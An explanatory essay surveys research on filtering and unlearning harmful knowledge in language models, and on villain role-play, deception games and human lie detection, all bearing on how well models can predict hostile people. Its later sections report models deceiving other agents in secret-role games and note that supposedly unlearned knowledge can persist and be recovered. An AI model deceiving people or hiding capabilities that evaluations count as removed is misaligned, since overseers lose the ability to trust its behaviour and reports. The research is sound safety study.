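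The models had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens. Some had the rewritten material in their training data from the start. Others trained only on safe text for the first 20% or 60% of training, before the rewritten material was added. A last group trained only on safe text throughout, which amounts to ordinary filtering.

Under ordinary sampling, the base models trained only on safe text completed harmful requests most often, and those that received the rewritten material after 20% or 60% of training did so least often. Sam and colleagues connect this with the idea that a model has to understand harm to avoid it. However, the safe-text training data also included none of the refusals, which could explain the result even if the models did not differ in understanding.

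The evidence from the model's internal representations is more relevant to modeling adversaries. Linear probes separated safe from harmful text more accurately the earlier the researchers introduced the rewritten material, especially when it included the tags. Starting early also worked best when they used the tag to filter output, discarding any continuation in which the model gave the tag a high probability of coming next. A model trained this way can represent harmful text clearly and use that representation to avoid producing it, which is close to what a developer would want for malevolence.

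Rewriting didn't reduce general ability either. Models trained on the rewritten material from the start averaged 37.2% on seven standard tests, compared with 36.1% for those trained only on safe text. On a trivia test, they scored 12.7%, compared with 6.0%. The researchers attribute such gains to the quality of the synthetic text, so the information about harm didn't necessarily cause them.

Rewriting is probably the form of data filtering least likely to make a model lose knowledge, but it could lower the probability the model assigns to hostile acts. Suppose a developer rewrites thousands of stories about bitter employees, and in most of the new versions the employee decides against sabotage and talks to a counsellor. A model trained on them could still describe sabotage, but it would underestimate how often bitter employees commit it. To avoid this, a developer could let the model that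 does the rewriting add commentary but forbid it to change what the people in the stories did. Sam and colleagues measured safety and general ability rather than forecasts, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published a comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters, with and without filtering. The company had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data before releasing the model's weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the version trained with this material solved 90.5% of the tasks in Moonshot's test of hacking ability. The released version solved 81%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

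The test is hard. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model receives the source code of a program such as the Linux kernel, the compiled program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It then has three attempts to make the program run code that the model chooses, with the usual protections switched on.

Filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the unfiltered version had scored 57 percentage points higher than Kimi K3, and filtering removed only about a sixth of that gain. According to Maier, Moonshot traced the rise in hacking ability to security content in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both but kept the general coding tasks. Much of the skill needed to attack a program is evidently ordinary programming skill, which the model could learn from harmless material.

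The filter also applied only to the later part of training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so the model started with whatever K3 had already learned about attacks. Removing the same material from pretraining might have degraded the model much more.

The figures suggest that a developer can remove hostile material late in training without severely reducing a model's knowledge of attacks. They don't show how the removal affects a model's defensive skill, because the test measures only whether a model can carry out an attack. A defender deciding which flaws to repair first needs some of the same skill, so the lost 9.5 points could matter. Moonshot argues that an openly available model will help defenders, for example by checking old code that nobody has reviewed for security, but that argument is about access to the model,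 not the effect of removing the material.

Hacking skill is also separate from understanding why someone attacks. Two people who can exploit the same flaw may want different things, and a model that can no longer write the exploit could still predict both of them well. The administrator doesn't need an exploit, because his password still works.

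## Unlearning harmful concepts after training

Filtering has to happen before a model learns the material. If a developer finds that a finished model is vindictive, training a new one on cleaner text may cost too much, and unlearning is cheaper. The developer supplies a forget set of examples to erase and usually a retain set of examples to leave intact. The unlearning method then adjusts the model's existing weights.

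### Gradient ascent and representation misdirection

A language model's loss on a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. Ordinary training moves the weights a small step at a time in whatever direction lowers the loss. Gradient ascent runs this procedure backwards on the forget set:

new weights = old weights + η × gradient of the loss on the forget set

where η is the step size. If the forget set contains the sentence "he deleted the backups to punish her", each step makes the model less likely to continue "he deleted the backups to" with "punish".

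The procedure has no natural stopping point, because −log p grows without limit as p approaches zero. A model that takes too many steps ends up writing nonsense on every subject. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) warn in their review, *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, that the reversed gradient also disrupts knowledge unrelated to the forget set. Developers therefore usually alternate the unlearning steps with ordinary training on the retain set, or penalise the model for drifting from its original predictions on that set.

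Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's activations instead of its outputs. The developer picks one layer and a fixed random vector r, then trains the weights to minimise

|h(forget) − r|² + α × |h(retain) − original h(retain)|²

where h is the activation at that layer. The first term pushes the activations for forget-set text towards r, which means nothing to the later layers. The second keeps the activations for retain-set text close to those of a frozen copy of the original model, and α sets how much this matters.

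Barez and colleagues cite a finding that much of RMU's effect comes from noise that enters the activations when the model detects a harmful context, rather than from removing the knowledge. If so, an assistant that had unlearned revenge this way would still recognise the head of security's question as one about revenge, but would answer it badly. It would appear to have lost the knowledge, though much of it might still be there. People can often recover what a model has supposedly unlearned, sometimes just by fine-tuning it briefly on harmless text.

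### Why nearby knowledge suffers most

An ideal unlearning method would produce the same model as training without the forget set. In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) examined, example by example, where unlearned models differ from retrained ones.

The reason for the pattern they found is easiest to see in linear regression, where the model's prediction for an example x is w·x. Suppose that the model's error on a forgotten example f is e. One step of gradient ascent on the squared error adds 2ηe × f to the weights, so the prediction for some other example q changes by

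2ηe × (q·f)

Dolgova and Stich prove that, with plenty of data, the expected extra loss on a retained example q compared with retraining is proportional to the square of q's overlap with f. No other property of q matters here. If all the examples have length 1, a retained example with an overlap of 0.8 has 64 times the expected extra loss of one with an overlap of 0.1.

They then tested image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, by deleting half of the training pictures of couches. After gradient ascent, accuracy on the whole test set was only 2.5 percentage points below that of a retrained model, but the gap was much larger for couches. Accuracy was 66.6% on the couch pictures that the model was supposed to keep, against 99.7% after retraining, and 31.0% on new couch pictures, against 49.6%.

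A retain set offers limited protection. Dolgova and Stich also analysed a method that trains the model on random labels for the forget set and correct labels for the retain set. In the idealised case, this restores the right predictions for every retained training example, but not for other examples that resemble the forgotten ones. A developer could fill the retain set with good analyses of insider sabotage, check that the model still handles them, and release a model that gets the administrator's case wrong because the retain set did not include it.

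Language models show the same proximity effect. In *What Should LLMs Forget*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) found that retained facts degraded more the closer they lay to the forget set in a model's internal representations. They also tested a range of methods on a benchmark of facts about famous people. One common method, which treats the forget-set answers as rejected answers in preference training, lowered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score from 76.9 to 31.5 on the target facts and from 87.6 to 72.1 on neighbouring facts. Its accuracy on MMLU went from 63.3% to 62.8%. One version of Xu and colleagues' own method trained the model more often on the nearest retained examples, which raised the score on neighbouring facts from 61.6 to 67.7 but left most of the damage in place.

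### Facts that the forget set shares with other sources

Sometimes the model should keep a fact in the forget set because other sources contain it too. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called DUSK to study this problem. They invented 120 professors and wrote five documents about them, each in a different style, such as an interview or a news story. Sixty of the professors appear in all five documents, and each document also has twelve of its own. After fine-tuning a Llama model on all five documents, they tried to make it unlearn one. The first three columns of the table show how closely the model's answers matched the correct ones, from 0 to 100, and the last shows its average score on six general tests.

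| Model | Facts only in the forgotten document | Facts in all five | Facts only in the other documents | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 | 40.3 |
| Retrained without the document | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 | 40.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| Gradient ascent plus retain set | 38.2 | 63.7 | 63.6 | 39.0 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 | 39.1 |

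Gradient ascent roughly halved the score on the shared facts, even though those facts all appear in the four remaining documents. RMU did less damage, but the model also kept most of what it was supposed to forget. Jeung and colleagues ran each method until the score on facts from the other documents fell below 70, which partly explains the losses on those facts. They set no such rule for the shared facts. General ability hardly changed, as in the experiments on couches and famous people.

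A forget set of vindictive messages would overlap with material the developer wants to keep, because case studies and novels also show what humiliation does to people and how they pick a target. DUSK suggests that a model could lose this understanding even if the developer kept the case studies and novels out of the forget set. The danger may be smaller for revenge than for invented professors, though. The model had learned about the professors in five passes over five documents, whereas it would have learned about revenge from an enormous variety of text, and knowledge learned from so many sources is probably harder to remove.

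### Blind spots in security work

Barez and colleagues worry that unlearning could weaken a model's own safeguards. A model that has lost its detailed understanding of security vulnerabilities might fail to identify or avoid similar ones in new contexts. They report no experiment on this. The proximity effect makes it more plausible, because a new vulnerability resembles the forgotten ones far more than it resembles anything in a general knowledge test. Longpre and colleagues measured a comparable loss from filtering, which reduced the amount of toxic text in models' training data and made them worse at recognising it.

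According to the same review, models can rebuild a removed ability by combining the harmless knowledge that remains, for instance by working out an exploit from basic programming concepts. The review presents this as a problem, but it could help a defender. A model that had unlearned every account of workplace revenge could still infer that a man who wants his manager to suffer, and who can log in, might target the backups. It would be much worse at estimating how likely this is, since reasoning from first principles doesn't reveal how many people in his position act on the wish.

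### Harmful and benign uses of one concept

In the experiments on couches and professors, forgetting means deleting examples. In *ConceptGuard*, Kale and Harris (2026) seek a model that stops using a concept harmfully but still uses it well, which is closer to what a developer would want for malevolence.

The benchmark has 2,583 pairs of texts covering 68 concepts. Cybersecurity is the most common, with 302 pairs, followed by social engineering (manipulating people into giving up access or information) with 219. In each pair, a harmful response goes into the forget set and a benign response about the same concept goes into the retain set. One pair matches a request for a script that steals user data with a question about how to protect such data.

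Kale and Harris fine-tuned aligned models on both halves and then tried to make them unlearn the harmful half. They measured how much the models' answers overlapped with the original responses, from 0 to 1. A second model scored answers to the harmful questions for harmfulness and answers to the benign ones for helpfulness. The separation score is

separation = helpfulness − harmfulness

These are the results for Qwen-2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters:

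| Model | Harmful overlap | Benign overlap | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Fine-tuned on both halves | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.52 | −0.13 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| UNDIAL | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| SimNPO | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| RMU | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
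| Trained to refuse | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Benign half only | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

Gradient ascent cut the harmful overlap from 0.68 to 0.12, but it also cut the benign overlap from 0.70 to 0.09, even though the researchers were training the model on the retain set at the same time. The resulting model was useless, and its low harmfulness score is weaker evidence of success than it seems, because the scoring model was instructed to give incomprehensible answers a low score.

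UNDIAL, which trains a model on its own predictions after lowering the scores of the unwanted tokens, did little better. SimNPO penalises the probability of the harmful responses with an objective adapted from preference training. SimNPO and RMU kept the models reasonably helpful but left them about twice as harmful as the original model was before training on the harmful half.

The last row comes from a model that Kale and Harris trained only on the benign responses. Its separation of 0.56 is more than double RMU's, and the gap was similar on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, at 0.62 against 0.31. A model can therefore be good at the benign uses without having the harmful ones, but the unlearning methods don't achieve this. However, this model started from the original Qwen, whose pretraining data presumably included plenty about fraud and hacking, so the comparison shows what happens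 when nobody adds a harmful habit, not what a model with no knowledge of harm would be like.

Training the model to refuse the harmful requests also beat every unlearning method on separation. But this training isn't meant to remove knowledge, and the model's lower helpfulness suggests that it also learned to refuse some benign questions.

RMU worked better on larger models. Its separation was 0.26 on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen, 0.37 at 7 billion and 0.53 at 32 billion. Part of this rise isn't due to RMU, because the original models also improved from 0.22 to 0.38. But RMU's advantage over the original grew from 0.04 to 0.15, so the prospects for frontier models may be better than the table suggests.

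Social engineering is the concept closest to malevolence in the benchmark, and its results depend on the model. It was among the three best-separated concepts with all four unlearning methods on Llama, but with none of them on the smallest Qwen. Automation ranked near the top for three methods on that Qwen and at the bottom for all four on Llama. A developer who cleanly unlearned manipulation in one model would therefore have little reason to expect the same result in another.

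ConceptGuard has a more basic limitation as evidence about how well AI systems model adversaries. Its benign responses mostly explain how to recognise or prevent something, and its questions come from the same responses the models trained on. An assistant could therefore do well by repeating advice about suspicious emails, even if it were unable to predict which employee is about to send one.

### Edits that avoid benign directions

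*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) develops one proposed fix, which is to confine the edit to directions the model doesn't use for benign questions. A two-dimensional example shows the appeal and the drawback of this approach.

Suppose that a model represents benign questions about a topic along b = (1, 0) and harmful ones along f = (0.8, 0.6). Both directions have length 1, and their overlap is 0.8. An unrestricted edit deletes whatever part of an activation lies along f. It deletes a harmful activation completely, but it also takes

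(b·f) × f = 0.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.64, 0.48)

out of a benign one. This piece has a length of 0.8, so the edit hits the benign question at 80% of full strength.

The protected edit first removes the part of its input that lies along b. A benign activation becomes (0, 0), so the edit has nothing to act on. A harmful activation becomes (0, 0.6), so the edit can act only on what remains. If it then deletes the part of that remainder that lies along f, it removes 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, of the harmful activation. A developer could train the edit to act more strongly on the remaining component, but this would also do more damage to anything else the model represents there.

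Protecting benign uses limits unlearning much more as their overlap with harmful uses grows. At an overlap of c, the component that unlearning can still change is √(1 − c²), which is 0.995 when c is 0.1 but only 0.31 when c is 0.95. Protection therefore barely limits unlearning when the two uses are already well separated, but achieves little when they are badly entangled.

In a real model, benign questions occupy many directions. Ronchetti ran ConceptGuard's benign questions through four models with 3 or 4 billion parameters and found the smallest set of directions that held 95% of the activations' squared size. In the layers chosen for editing, that set took up 8% of the dimensions on average. The remaining directions leave plenty of room for an edit, but they may not contain much of the harmful material.

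One version of the method deletes the harmful directions in a single calculation. The more successful version uses gradient ascent on hacking texts to train a small set of extra weights, which can respond only to the unprotected directions. The table shows results before and after unlearning with the trained version. Random guessing would score 25% on the test of hacking knowledge.

| Model | Complied with harmful requests | Hacking knowledge | MMLU |
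|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5% → 3.9% | 49.3% → 48.0% | 73.9% → 72.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6% → 23.3% | 41.1% → 40.6% | 57.1% → 56.3% |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0% → 66.9% | 38.4% → 28.1% | 52.4% → 32.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8% → 99.6% | 42.7% → 42.1% | 58.0% → 58.2% |

The edit barely reduced Qwen's knowledge of hacking and mainly made the model refuse more often. It had no effect on SmolLM3, which had rarely refused anything before. Only Granite lost much of this knowledge, and it also suffered the most collateral damage, with MMLU accuracy falling by 20 points.

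All four models still answered at least 99.6% of the benign questions. This figure measures only whether the models complied, not whether their answers were correct. It also can't show what the protection preserved, because an unprotected version of the edit on Qwen didn't reduce benign compliance either.

The drawback of protection is clearer, since it left the model more likely to comply with harmful requests that followed benign examples. Ronchetti also placed up to four benign questions and answers before each harmful request, which can make a model more likely to cooperate. Averaged over these tests and the plain requests, the original Qwen complied 22.6% of the time, the protected version 10.0% and the unprotected one 1.3%. Ronchetti attributes this to the unprotected edit disrupting how the model handled the benign examples, so they no longer had much influence on it. On plain requests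 alone, the protected version complied less often than the unprotected one, at 1.5% against 4.2%.

### What a forget set for spite would contain

Unlearning works best when the developer can identify the specific data to remove. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), Bogen, Cooper and colleagues argue that developers can remove discrete pieces of training data but can't target a general concept that a model has learned from many of them. In their example, a developer could delete every copyrighted picture of Spiderman, and the model might still learn what he looks like from photographs of people in Halloween costumes. Deleting everything to do with spiders, comic books and the colours red and blue might work, but the model would also lose a lot of other knowledge.

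Spite is even harder to unlearn, because it is a motive and can show up in many forms. Barez and colleagues mention attempts to unlearn toxic text and social bias, and ConceptGuard adds social engineering, but these are ways of talking, patterns of prejudice and tactics rather than motives. A thief who wants the customer list and an administrator who wants revenge could send the same phishing email. A model that had unlearned how to write that email might be just as spiteful as before. Barez and colleagues argue more generally that values emerge from a model's broader knowledge and abilities, so removing selected knowledge can't reliably change them.

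A collection of stories and reports about spiteful people is the most obvious forget set for spite, but it would be a poor choice because it would remove knowledge that an adversary model needs. The model learns from these texts how people with a given weight a on others' payoffs behave, which is the term P(actions | a) in the formula for inferring someone's spite from their actions. Erasing this knowledge would make the assistant worse at predicting the administrator, and it might have no effect on the a that governs the assistant's own choices.

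A better forget set would contain examples of the assistant itself acting out of spite, and the retain set would contain accurate forecasts of spite in other people. Unlearning with these sets would be much like preference training in which the graders only reject answers. Bogen and colleagues similarly say that methods that suppress outputs resemble alignment techniques more than unlearning. The risk would therefore be the same as in preference training. A model that becomes less likely to write "I deleted his files because he embarrassed me" may also become less likely to write "he will delete her files because she embarrassed him".

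The two sentences differ almost only in who has the motive, so the proximity effect could be severe. But in the dialogues that Sofroniew and colleagues studied, the directions for the current speaker's emotions barely overlapped with those for the other party's, so a protected edit could remove almost all of the assistant's own hostility without changing how it models the person it is talking to.

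But the administrator isn't part of the conversation, and the overlap may be greater for absent people, which would leave much less that a protected edit could change. A developer could measure the overlap before changing any weights by comparing the activations when the assistant acts spitefully with those when it correctly forecasts someone else's spite. If the overlap were as high as 0.95, marking the knowledge as a description of hostile people would probably be better than trying to erase it.

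## Whether recognising malice depends on being able to act it out

If recognising malice depends on being able to act it out, a model that has become bad at acting maliciously should also have become worse at recognising malice in others. Simulation theory gives this idea some support, because it holds that people predict others by running their own decision-making on pretended motives. Portrayal is much easier to test than forecasting, because researchers can tell any model to play a villain and grade the performance. Aligned models do poorly on such tests, but this is a security concern only if a model that plays a malicious person badly also predicts one badly.

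### How models play villains

*Too Good to be Bad* introduced Moral RolePlay, a test made from scenes in novels. It has 800 characters, 200 at each of four moral levels, from paragons such as Jean Valjean to villains such as the sadistic boy king Joffrey Baratheon. The model receives a character's profile and a scene, and an instruction to perform as an expert actor. A second model then lists every lapse from the profile and rates its severity from 1 to 5. The score is

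5 − 0.5 × total severity − 0.1 × worst single lapse + 0.15 × number of turns

Across 18 models, the average score was 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The drop from good to selfish characters (0.43) is almost five times the drop from selfish to villainous ones (0.09). An egoist in this test puts his own interests first without necessarily wishing anyone harm, while a villain tries to hurt people. So most of the difficulty comes from selfishness, and malevolence in the narrow sense adds little. If forecasts followed the same pattern, the assistant would misjudge an administrator who copies the customer list for money almost as badly as one who deletes the backups for revenge.

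An earlier version of *Too Good to be Bad* breaks the villains' penalties down by trait. Hypocritical, deceitful and selfish villains had some of the highest penalties, at 3.55, 3.54 and 3.52. Manipulative villains (3.39) and cruel ones (3.33) were slightly below the average of 3.41 for negative traits, although the paper names both traits among the main problems. The 23 villains described as loyal had a penalty of 3.74, higher than any of these. Each character has several traits but only one penalty, so the figures can't show which trait raised it.

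The researchers also describe how the portrayals fail. In one scene, two scheming fantasy rulers try to outwit each other. Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning switched on, turned this into a shouting match with insults and physical threats, and lost 16 points. GLM-4.6, which played villains best in the test, kept the scene as a battle of wits and lost 8. The researchers suggest that safety training may penalise deceptive language more than plain aggression. An assistant with this tendency would predict threats from the administrator, and might treat a polite farewell email as a good sign.

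Letting models reason first didn't help. Among the seven models that could answer with or without reasoning, villains scored 2.57 with it and 2.59 without. The researchers attribute the whole pattern to safety alignment, and the Claude models did rank much lower as villains than as general chatbots. But the experiment compared only finished assistants, not their earlier versions, so it can't distinguish an effect of alignment from villains simply being harder to write.

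### Lost knowledge or restrained acting

Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*. They wrote profiles of 211 characters, about half from films and television and half newly invented, and presented each profile both as a structured form and as prose. Five models then answered interview questions in character and acted out scenes with three characters. The characters' fame and the format of the profiles made little difference, but the characters' moral disposition mattered a lot. In the acted scenes, all five models scored 5.9 to 9.2 points lower when at least two of the three characters were immoral.

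These portrayals preserved personality traits such as extraversion fairly well. They lost the most accuracy on the characters' motivations, especially their goals and moral values. This is about the worst kind of error for an adversary model, because the administrator's motive distinguishes theft from sabotage.

Jun and colleagues also compared versions of OLMo-3.1-32B from before and after preference training. The first two rows of the table show how faithfully each version followed the characters' profiles. The other rows show an attempt to improve two different models without retraining them.

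| Model | Mostly moral scenes | Mostly immoral scenes |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo before preference training | 15.9 | 13.4 |
| OLMo after preference training | 16.7 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary output | 11.4 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, adjusted output | 13.9 | 14.4 |
| Mistral-Small, ordinary output | 27.1 | 15.8 |
| Mistral-Small, adjusted output | 26.2 | 24.4 |

Preference training nearly halved OLMo's fidelity to immoral characters and slightly raised its fidelity to moral ones. The scenes with immoral characters became better stories, though, so the model hadn't become worse at writing in general.

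The adjustment runs the model twice for every token, once with the full profile and once with a sanitised profile that leaves out the immoral parts. It then exaggerates the difference:

adjusted score = full-profile score + α × (full-profile score − sanitised-profile score)

The scores are log-probabilities, and Jun and colleagues set α to 1. Suppose the model gives "deletes" a probability of 10% after reading that the administrator is vindictive, and 5% after reading a version that omits this. The new weight for "deletes" is 0.10² / 0.05 = 0.20, and the weight for everything else is 0.90² / 0.95 = 0.85. After rescaling, the probability of deletion is 19%. (Nothing in the formula makes 19% the right answer. Jun and colleagues chose α to get good portrayals, and a forecaster would have to choose it by checking predictions against real cases.)

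Arithmetic on a model's own outputs can't add information that the model lacks. The large gains therefore suggest that the models still had much of what they needed to play immoral characters, but that it influenced their writing too little. Firmly telling Qwen to stay in character raised its overall score for immoral scenes only from 18.9 to 19.7, while the adjustment raised it to 22.6. Even after the adjustment, a safety classifier flagged fewer than 0.7% of the immoral characters' lines, so most of what the adjustment brought out was harmless.

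Jun and colleagues didn't report the adjustment on OLMo, so nobody knows whether it would restore what preference training removed there. The profile also gives the model a good deal of information about how the character thinks, whereas the head of security may know only that the administrator left angry. The experiment is evidence that the models haven't lost the knowledge, but it can't distinguish whether an answer has become less probable or is being withheld. Testing that would require asking the same models to predict what the immoral characters will do, as well as to play them.

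### Models as criminals and detectives

In *PRISON*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested eight models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on both acting out malice and recognising it. They rewrote the plots of ten crime films into 60 scenarios that no model could trace back to the films. In one, a married entrepreneur has crashed into another car after a quarrel with his mistress, and she wants to call the police. The model played the culprit for five turns, writing both his private thoughts and his words. GPT-4o, which could see everything, then checked each spoken sentence for false statements, framing of other people, psychological manipulation, faked emotion and excuses for immoral behaviour.

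For every model, more than half of the sentences showed at least one of these traits. Explicit instructions to carry out or cover up a crime raised the share by only about five percentage points. Manipulation was the most common trait, at around 40%. That is surprising if models are bad at playing schemers, but Wu and colleagues counted how often manipulation appeared, while Moral RolePlay graded how well the performance suited a particular character. The entrepreneur also wants to escape punishment, which doesn't require malice.

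The models then had to name the traits in each spoken sentence. They saw the sentences and part of the background, but not the private thoughts. On average, their answers matched GPT-4o's labels on 44% of sentences.

A match required exactly the right set of traits, and five traits allow 32 different sets, so this figure doesn't mean that the models did worse than a coin toss at spotting lies. Labelling every sentence as having none of the traits would have scored a little under 50%, because GPT-4o, the judge, found no trait in somewhat fewer than half of them. The average model therefore matched the judge about as often as that rule would have, although unlike the rule it detected some deception.

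The models also made different kinds of mistakes. The GPT models missed more than half of the cases of most traits, and GPT-3.5 Turbo missed over 80%. Claude caught most of them but also wrongly flagged many sentences. In a security team, the GPT models' errors would leave the administrator's login open, while Claude's would lead to investigations of many people who had resigned for innocent reasons.

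Wu and colleagues found that models that expressed more criminal traits were worse at recognising them, with a correlation of −0.78. This is the opposite of what we would expect if recognising malice depended on being able to act it out. They suggest that whatever makes a model express fewer of these traits may also help it recognise them. That would be good news for developers, but the sample was only eight models, which differed in much besides their criminal tendencies. The correlation could also partly reflect how the models were tested. If each model labelled dialogues it had produced itself, a model that behaved better would have had more innocent sentences to label, and those are probably easier to get right.

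### Games that separate lying from detecting

Party games such as Mafia, in which some players have secret roles and lie about them, give a cleaner test because the rules settle who is lying. Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, reduced Mafia to an argument among three players. The detective knows who the mafioso is, the mafioso denies it, and a villager who knows nothing has to decide which of them to believe. Ten models played 14,000 games. The researchers fitted the mafioso's chance of winning, p, with

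log(p / (1 − p)) = v × (m − d)

where m is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at disclosing the truth, and v is how strongly the villager responds to the difference. If the detective is better by 1 and v is 2, the mafioso wins 12% of games. If v is 0, the villager votes at random and the mafioso wins half.

The formula gives each model separate scores for deceiving and detecting, and it predicted the results of held-out match-ups well. Grok 3 Mini was the best detector and voted correctly 85.7% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, a larger and more expensive model, was right 50.6% of the time, no better than guessing. In one game it wrote that it was leaning towards believing the detective, then voted to arrest her. This looks more like a failure to act on what it had understood than a failure to understand the liar, though it is only one game.

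Detection, as defined in these games, is also fairly different from understanding malice. A villager with a high v follows whichever player argues better, so when the mafioso argues better than the detective, a higher v makes the villager more likely to be fooled. The mafioso lies because the rules require it, so a model could become excellent at this game without learning anything about grudges.

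In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao and Vats (2026) had GPT-4o agents play 35 games of Mafia and used GPT-4 Turbo to identify the mafia from the transcripts. It did worse on these games than on games between people. Kao and Vats conclude that the models deceive better than people do, but GPT-4 Turbo may just have learned more about how people give themselves away. Either way, the detector didn't catch the liars easily despite closely resembling them, contrary to what a simple version of simulation theory would suggest.

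Newer models will often deceive. In the game studied in *Four Bridges* (2026), only one agent is told which room is deadly. GPT-5.6 Terra deceived the others in 6% of its runs as the informed agent, while Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 did so in every run. The two Claude models usually proposed the deadly room to another agent, and Grok most often kept quiet or went along with a plan that put someone in it. Assistant training has evidently left these models able to act deceptively.

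Their deception can be subtle, too. *Lies We Can See* (2026) cites a finding by Milkowski and Weninger that impostors in Among Us, another game of secret roles, rely on equivocation more than outright lies. This is very different from the shouting match in Moral RolePlay. Perhaps a model with something to gain from a lie works out what would fool the other players, while a model told to play a villain writes the way villains are supposed to sound. If so, a villain's monologue would be a poor guide to what the model knows about deceiving people. The head of security might learn more by giving the assistant the administrator's aims and access in a simulation and watching what it does, if it is willing to take part.

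### Trust, deceit and detection in people

Psychologists have tested several versions of the proverb on people. In *Social interaction basis of cooperators' and competitors' beliefs about others* (1970), Kelley and Stahelski inferred from earlier Prisoner's Dilemma experiments that competitive players believe everyone else is competitive, while cooperative players believe that some people are cooperative and others competitive. They proposed that this happens because competitors create the behaviour they expect. A competitor betrays a cooperative partner, the partner retaliates, and the competitor concludes that the partner was competitive all along.

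A predictor that uses Bayes' rule could make the same mistake if it ignored its own part in provoking the other player. On this account, hostile people would be worse at modeling adversaries than decent people, because they can't tell an enemy from someone defending themselves. But later tests gave mixed results. Bixenstine, Lowenfeld and Englehart wrote in *Role enactment versus typology* (1981) that tests up to then had left the hypothesis in some doubt. Other studies from around that time, cited in *Not Pollyannas* (Carter and Weber, 2010), found that prosocial people predicted others' choices better than individualistic or competitive people did.

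Carter and Weber studied trust. They first asked 46 business students to choose between two managers to interview job applicants, some of whom might lie. The managers differed only in how much they trusted people, and 39 students chose the less trusting one. In the main experiment, 29 participants filled in a questionnaire on how trustworthy they thought people generally were. Days later, they watched eight mock job interviews. Four of the applicants told the truth, and the other four each told at least three substantial lies.

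The more trusting participants were better at picking out the liars (correlation 0.54), but trust was not significantly correlated with recognising the honest applicants (0.12). Trust explained 24% of the variation in how well people distinguished liars from truth-tellers, after controlling for any general tendency to say "liar". The less trusting participants were just as confident in their judgments. However, with only 29 participants, the true correlation between trust and spotting liars could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.75. The participants also all judged the same four liars.

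In this sample, then, an observer who expects little dishonesty can still be good at noticing it. Carter and Weber think one reason may be that trusting people take more risks, get cheated more often and learn from it. Training a language model to sound trusting wouldn't by itself give it this benefit. It would need feedback on whom it had wrongly believed, which ordinary preference training doesn't provide.

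The best human evidence for the proverb comes from *You can't kid a kidder* (Wright, Berry and Bird, 2012). In small groups, 51 adults took turns giving a true or false opinion on topics such as a smoking ban, for about 20 seconds each, while the others judged whether the speaker was lying. The most believable speaker and the best judge each won £50. People who were harder to catch tended to be better at catching others, with a correlation of 0.35. Neither skill was related to IQ or empathy.

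Two earlier studies, in which people didn't interact face to face, had found no such link. In 2015 the same laboratory found the link again in 75 new participants, with a correlation of 0.47 (Wright, Berry and colleagues, *Good Liars Are Neither 'Dark' Nor Self-Deceptive*). *Deceptively simple* (2013), a review by Wright, Berry and Bird published between the two experiments, noted that other laboratories had yet to test the finding. Participants were right 54% of the time in the first experiment and 51% in the second, so the correlations describe differences among people who mostly did little better than guessing.

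The 2015 experiment is more useful for AI developers because it also measured participants' dispositions, including the Dark Triad. The table shows how each disposition correlates with each skill, with signs set so that a positive number always means people higher in that disposition performed better.

| Trait | Lying successfully | Detecting lies |
|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 0.10 | −0.03 |
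| Narcissism | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| Psychopathy | 0.06 | −0.06 |
| Finding lies acceptable | 0.25 | −0.02 |

Only the 0.25 is statistically significant. People who were comfortable with lying lied better, but they were no better at catching liars. Psychopathy didn't help with either. With a sample of 75, there could still be a small advantage in detection, with a true correlation with psychopathy as high as about 0.17. The participants were ordinary volunteers who filled in a questionnaire, and people with severe psychopathy might differ. But the earlier research that Wright and colleagues cite also found no clear advantage in lie detection for psychopathic people, although the link came close to significance in one study.

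In people, skill at deceiving may help with detecting deception, but there is no good evidence that a malevolent disposition does. Preference training could affect a model's disposition and its skill differently. The human results give little reason to expect worse detection if training removes only the assistant's readiness to deceive. But if training also stops the model from working out what a convincing lie would look like, the link Wright and colleagues found between deceiving well and detecting deception is a reason for concern.

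The comparison is limited in two ways. People learn to lie partly through practice, whereas a language model can learn about deception from millions of accounts by liars, victims and detectives without telling a lie itself. The tasks also differ, because the volunteers had to judge whether a stranger really opposed a smoking ban, while the head of security needs to know what an angry man will do on Saturday, and he may not lie to anyone before he logs in.

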